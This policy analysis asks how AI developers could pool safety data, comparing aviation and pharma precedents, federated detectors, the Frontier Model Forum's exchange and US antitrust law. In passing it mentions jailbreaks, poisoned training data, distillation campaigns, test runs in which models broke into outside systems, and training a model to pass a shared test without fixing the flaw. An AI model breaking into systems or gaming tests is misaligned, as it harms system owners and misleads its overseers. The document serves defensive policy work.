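Central analysis has an advantage over federated training because analysts can use old records to answer new questions, while a federated model can only do the task its members trained it for. If one airline discovers a hazard, analysts can look for the same pattern at all the others, much as Anthropic searched its old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. However, central analysis requires airlines to trust MITRE with the records themselves.

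Airlines also need to trust the regulator, which funds the program and could in principle punish them for what they report. According to the official history of ASIAS, the founders won that trust by guaranteeing that they would use sensitive information only to advance safety. The program removes each operator's identity before combining the data, and NBAA, the business aviation association, counts confidentiality and non-punitive reporting among its founding values. It also matters that MITRE is neither an airline nor the regulator.

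Such protection may also limit how the data can be used. The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that FAA inspectors still had limited access to the system six years after its launch. More access could help inspectors do their work, but airlines might report less if they expected inspectors to read their data.

Nobody has cleanly measured how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and MITRE (2021) credits part of this to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an earlier joint effort by government and industry. ASIAS existed for little more than the last year of that period, so it cannot explain much of the fall. A more direct measure is the number of safety enhancements its data had led to, which was 19 when Aviation Week published *What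 ASIAS Has Wrought*, though this count does not show how well they worked.

Small operators probably gain most from pooling data. NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing* points out that many of them do not fly enough to understand their risks from their own data. A large airline has many flights of its own to learn from, but it can also learn from problems that other operators have had and it has not.

### How far AI developers resemble them

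The members of these pools mostly saw different parts of the same problem. A molecule attaches to a protein equally strongly in any company's laboratory, and two airlines with the same type of aircraft can have the same fault. AI developers face the same attackers but have different models, so the precedents support pooling records of attacks, for example to train a common detector, more than pooling estimates of which safeguards work.

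Although the chemistry was shared, the data from the five companies in the protein project were not uniform. The companies had to agree on formats, quality thresholds and rules for dividing training data from test data, which NetEase (网易) describes as the hardest part of the training. Companies that develop antibodies and other biological drugs have a similar problem because their data come from varied tests and experimental conditions, as Amgen's Marti Head explains in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. AI developers would have more to settle, since Google and Anthropic did not even agree on whether similar break-ins counted as misalignment. They would first need a common format for describing incidents, which would be useful even if they never trained anything together.

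AI developers would also be sharing something closer to their product. Drug companies sell drugs, which the protein model helps them find, and airlines sell flights. AI developers sell the models themselves, and a business customer may choose one because it resists attacks better. The drug companies reduced this problem by starting from a university's model instead of one of their own. AI developers could reduce it in a similar way by using a separate detector, though sharing a good one might still give away a competitive advantage.

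The drug companies also had far more examples, with 20,167 structures for one model, while Anthropic found only seven test runs with serious break-ins. No company could train much on seven examples, and six companies with seven each would have only 42. The airlines avoid this problem by pooling data from ordinary flights and reports of minor errors as well as accidents. AI developers could also include blocked attacks, near misses and cases that a model handled well. MELLODDY's experience with rough screening data suggests that such records can help even if some are of low quality.

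Chemistry also changes more slowly than AI. Apheris' *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data* (2025) announced the protein project in March 2025, and news of its results came in September 2026. Training took less than ten weeks, so much of the time went into other work, such as recruiting members, preparing data and getting security approvals. A molecule tested in 2025 behaves the same way a year and a half later, but by then an AI developer may have replaced the model in which it found a failure, and attackers may have changed their methods. Later rounds should be faster once the agreements and software are in place, but developers should not wait for the next round to warn each other about a new attack.

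AI developers may also find their secrets harder to protect. The protein researchers attacked their own model to see whether it would reveal its training data, and found no leak that an outsider could exploit. To confirm that a certain molecule was in the data, an attacker would already need its complete three-dimensional structure, which is the secret itself. A rival could much more easily guess what an AI incident looked like, write a few versions and test whether the shared model responded as if it had been trained on them. Removing names would not always hide the source, because a transcript's style can reveal which model wrote it.

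A pool of unequal members may need a different arrangement. In September 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly opened 18 models, trained on data that had cost it about $1 billion, to small biotechnology companies. These companies pay nothing, but in return their data is used to train Lilly's models. A large AI developer could offer smaller ones a detector on similar terms. The large developer would receive examples from customers and uses it does not serve, and the smaller ones would get protection they could not build alone.

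Companies can also create new data instead of sharing old records. OpenBind, a British-led project, aims to produce more than 500,000 structures of proteins with attached molecules within five years and publish them all. AI developers could jointly pay for red-team tests in the same way. They would not have to share users' conversations, and every developer could run the tests on its own models. But the tests would cover only hazards someone had thought of, and dangerous results would still have to stay private.

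## What AI developers share now, and what the law allows

Six large AI developers already exchange information about attacks and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. They share findings, examples and test data, but the Forum's public accounts don't mention joint training. Reports are the better way to pass on new or rare hazards, while federated learning is better for patterns that appear only across large numbers of private records. Developers can probably do both without breaking US antitrust law, though fear of breaking it has already kept companies from discussing some threats.

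### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information. It first tried this with published work, alerting researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and to OpenAI's reports on malicious use. After about a year of discussions with members' experts and lawyers, all the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

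- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as an opening for jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorized access to them. Members can share who may be behind an attempt and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

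The agreement covers only major risks to national security and public safety, and only members can take part. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including generating synthetic data for fine-tuning a model to close known safety gaps. A discovery at one company can therefore end up in another's training data, although each company trains its own models separately.

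Attackers' methods fit the three categories well. A model's own failures fit only if they reveal a dangerous capability or a security flaw, so an agent carelessly deleting a customer's files probably would not qualify. Countermeasures have no category, but members have shared some anyway. By February 2026 they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. It credits the exchange with helping members make their models safer but gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

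In its issue brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | Within a set time after a qualifying incident | As soon as somebody identifies an incident |
| Who | Companies, researchers and governments inform one another | A company notifies an authority | The affected company acts, with outside help if needed |
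| Why | To learn and prevent harm | To keep authorities informed | To contain the damage and recover |

Federated learning could serve only the first of these, information sharing, because it is too slow for an emergency and does not give an authority an account of what happened. The Forum also puts near misses and other events too minor for a formal report under information sharing. A pool would need these records most, since serious incidents are rare.

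The Forum recommends that taking part in an exchange should not itself trigger a duty to report to the government. Airlines rely on similar protection when they contribute to ASIAS. Without this protection, a developer might hesitate to send its visit counts to an aggregator. But if near misses stay within the industry, an authority may not notice that they are becoming more common.

None of the Forum's documents on the exchange mentions federated training on safety data. Private projects or projects outside the Forum could exist, so it is unclear whether any large AI developer takes part in such training.

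### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different way to find gaps by testing each other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they concentrated on publicly available models, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

Cross-testing avoids the problem of differing environments because the results concern the same model its developer wants to fix. It also exposes that model to tests its developer may not have thought of. But testing a released model reveals flaws only after the public has started using the model, and it does not draw on what either company has learned from its own users.

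The work also grows quickly with the number of companies. Two companies need two sets of tests, but six need 30 if each tests the models of the other five. If they shared their test scenarios instead, each company could run the others' scenarios on its own models, including unreleased ones. This would require only six contributions, but a company with a copy of a test can train its model to pass it without fixing the underlying weakness.

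### A standards body and a promise of alerts

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15, 2026, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. They were discussing a standards body, which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed in July. The proposal was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

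Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The body was tentatively named the "Standards Authority for Frontier AI".

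According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working to set up would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. In late September the companies had not decided who would lead it, who could join or whether it would run tests itself. It is unclear whether the body had launched by early December.

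Its reporting rules could give a federated pool the common incident format it would need. The body might also act as aggregator, but companies outside the founding three would need a reason to trust it.

On November 9, 2026, a wider group of six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign, so for now the alerts would leave out two companies whose models broke into outside systems during tests.

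### Reports or federated updates

A written report can explain why something went wrong, so developers with a different model can judge whether the same thing could happen to theirs. A federated update contains no explanation and is usually useful only to participants with the same network design.

Reports also work when there are very few cases. Suppose one of four developers in a pool contributes seven cases of a new hazard, the same as the number of test runs in which Anthropic found break-ins. With a learning rate of 0.05, importance averaging would remove just under 10% of the error in the common estimate. A one-page report could warn the other three developers the same day.

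Federated learning has the advantage when no single case reveals much. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 3% of fraudulent requests and 2% of honest ones. A company would need about 3,800 requests of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Six companies working together would each need about 640 of each kind. To test a single phrase, they could exchange counts. But a detector may combine thousands of weak signs in ways nobody could write down, and the conversations that contain them are private.

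The jailbreak collections that Forum members exchange fall in between, because they contain examples as well as explanations. If companies can share such examples, their rivals can train on them directly, which is simpler than federated learning and loses less information. Federated learning is worth the trouble mainly for records that companies can't hand over, such as users' conversations and business customers' files.

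Reports and federated learning could both help against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described large-scale Chinese campaigns to copy their models this way. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites a think tank's list of information that US companies could share to stop these campaigns, including account details, network origins, behavior patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt. They could exchange account details and hashes as simple lists. A jointly trained detector might work better for behavior patterns, especially if an attacker spreads its requests across companies so that each sees only a few.

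A report with a test scenario is usually the best way to share a model's failures, because other developers can then test how their own models behave. The best way to share a countermeasure depends on what it is. A report is enough to explain why tests should have no internet access, but a monitor that has to recognize subtle misuse may work better if several companies train it together.

Reports depend on somebody noticing a problem and deciding it is worth writing up, and readers can't tell from a few striking cases how common the problem is.

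One developer's report of a hazard can make later federated training more effective, because other developers may then find cases they had overlooked in their old logs. If the report raises the number of developers with data on the hazard from one to three, and they have equal shares of the cases, importance averaging cuts the data each one needs to a third.

### What US antitrust law prohibits

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including well-meant ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Felstead explains that courts apply this prohibition in two ways. They treat price fixing and market division as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits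 to competition.

An exchange of safety information would normally fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay new models is legally riskier, because a court could see it as a restriction of output, which may be illegal per se. Much of the 2026 debate was about such agreements, so its arguments do not always apply to sharing safety information.

Just Security warns that public safety arguments tend to do poorly even under the rule of reason, because that test is about competition. A pool would therefore do better to argue that its detector gives customers a better product. Federal agencies used to recognize more valuable products as a possible benefit of cooperation between competitors.

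This uncertainty discourages developers from talking to each other. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact colleagues at other companies directly, and reviewing each case can take so long that busy researchers don't ask.

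A federated pool might suffer less from this than informal contacts do. Its members would need a contract anyway, and their lawyers could review one fixed procedure in advance instead of every conversation. They might also benefit from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which encourages joint research. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. Courts would then apply the rule of reason, and a company that lost a lawsuit could owe actual damages instead of triple damages. According to Just Security, the law is of little use for AI safety because research moves too fast for formal contracts, but that objection is weaker for a project that takes months to set up.

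### Guidance, an exemption or neither

Companies have had less guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew guidelines from 2000 that described "safety zones" for cooperation unlikely to harm competition. Felstead proposes to restore and update them, with explicit protection for AI safety research. According to ProMarket, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, and data sharing is one of its topics.

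Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declared that antitrust law should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Such a statement does not block private lawsuits or state-law claims, and companies remained uncertain. In December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this law already covers relevant AI research. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, however, states that AI companies have no equivalent protection.

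The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would legally protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" about six kinds of risk, including weapons development, loss of control over AI systems, and theft or distillation by China and three other countries. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes, and recipients would need internal controls against other uses. The bill would not protect exchanges of price or cost information. It would also allow companies to coordinate delays if they notified the Justice Department first.

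Pooled training could fit these terms, because the bill defines assistance to include software and data. But the bill would not cover all safety experience. A detector for biological weapons requests would qualify more easily than one for fake invoices or romance scams. A separate detector would also be legally safer than joint training of the companies' main models, because joint training could improve their products in ways unrelated to security.

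The bill's prospects are uncertain. Earlier in 2026, its sponsors' side secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In September, however, Claims Journal described the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim.

Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, and cited the airline industry as a precedent. Evan Miller, a lawyer, likewise argues that existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But other companies may be less confident, particularly small ones with few lawyers. A Just Security article that favors the bill lists OpenAI among the companies that have suggested for years that antitrust concerns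 hold back cooperation. The people who wrote it have a stake in the matter, since their institute advised the bill's sponsors.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. The experts were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so they might well object less to a shared detector. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan. These often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but acceptable for a federated project.

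Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The government has been skeptical of their motives. In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A request limited to sharing safety information would be easier to defend, because it would not keep any product off the market.

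### Keeping the records local

Federated learning probably does not change the basic legal question. The Sherman Act applies to agreements, and companies that train a detector together have an agreement no matter where they store their records. The Schiff-Banks bill also does not distinguish between local and shared data.

Local storage could still reduce the risk. Competitors that read each other's logs might learn about customers, prices or planned products and compete less vigorously. An update to a small detector reveals much less. The record counts sent with each update need more care, since they could show how much business a company does. Secure aggregation would hide the individual counts, though less reliably with few participants.

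How members use the finished detector may matter more than where the data stays. If they all agreed to block every request above a certain risk score, they would be jointly deciding a feature of their products. Each company should therefore decide for itself whether to use the detector and how strict to make it. A pool needs common definitions for its training labels, but members should not turn these into a common policy on which customers to serve.

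### Developers outside the circle

Cooperation among the largest companies could put smaller ones at a disadvantage. In September 2026 the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. According to 李, some people in the industry also worry that the planned standards body could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open-source models. No startups belong to the Forum, and neither does SpaceXAI.

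Leaving out small developers would also make the pool less useful, because they may serve customers or run tests that the large ones don't. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, and ProMarket mentions plans for a center that would share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors.

Reports are easier for a startup to use than federated training, which takes engineers, computers and legal work. But dangerous material becomes harder to contain as more companies receive it. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a collection of jailbreaks, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six recipients and 45% with 60. The pool could instead give a wider group a finished detector without the examples used to build it. An attacker who obtained the detector could still practice against it, so smaller companies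 might do better to send their requests to a version the pool hosts.
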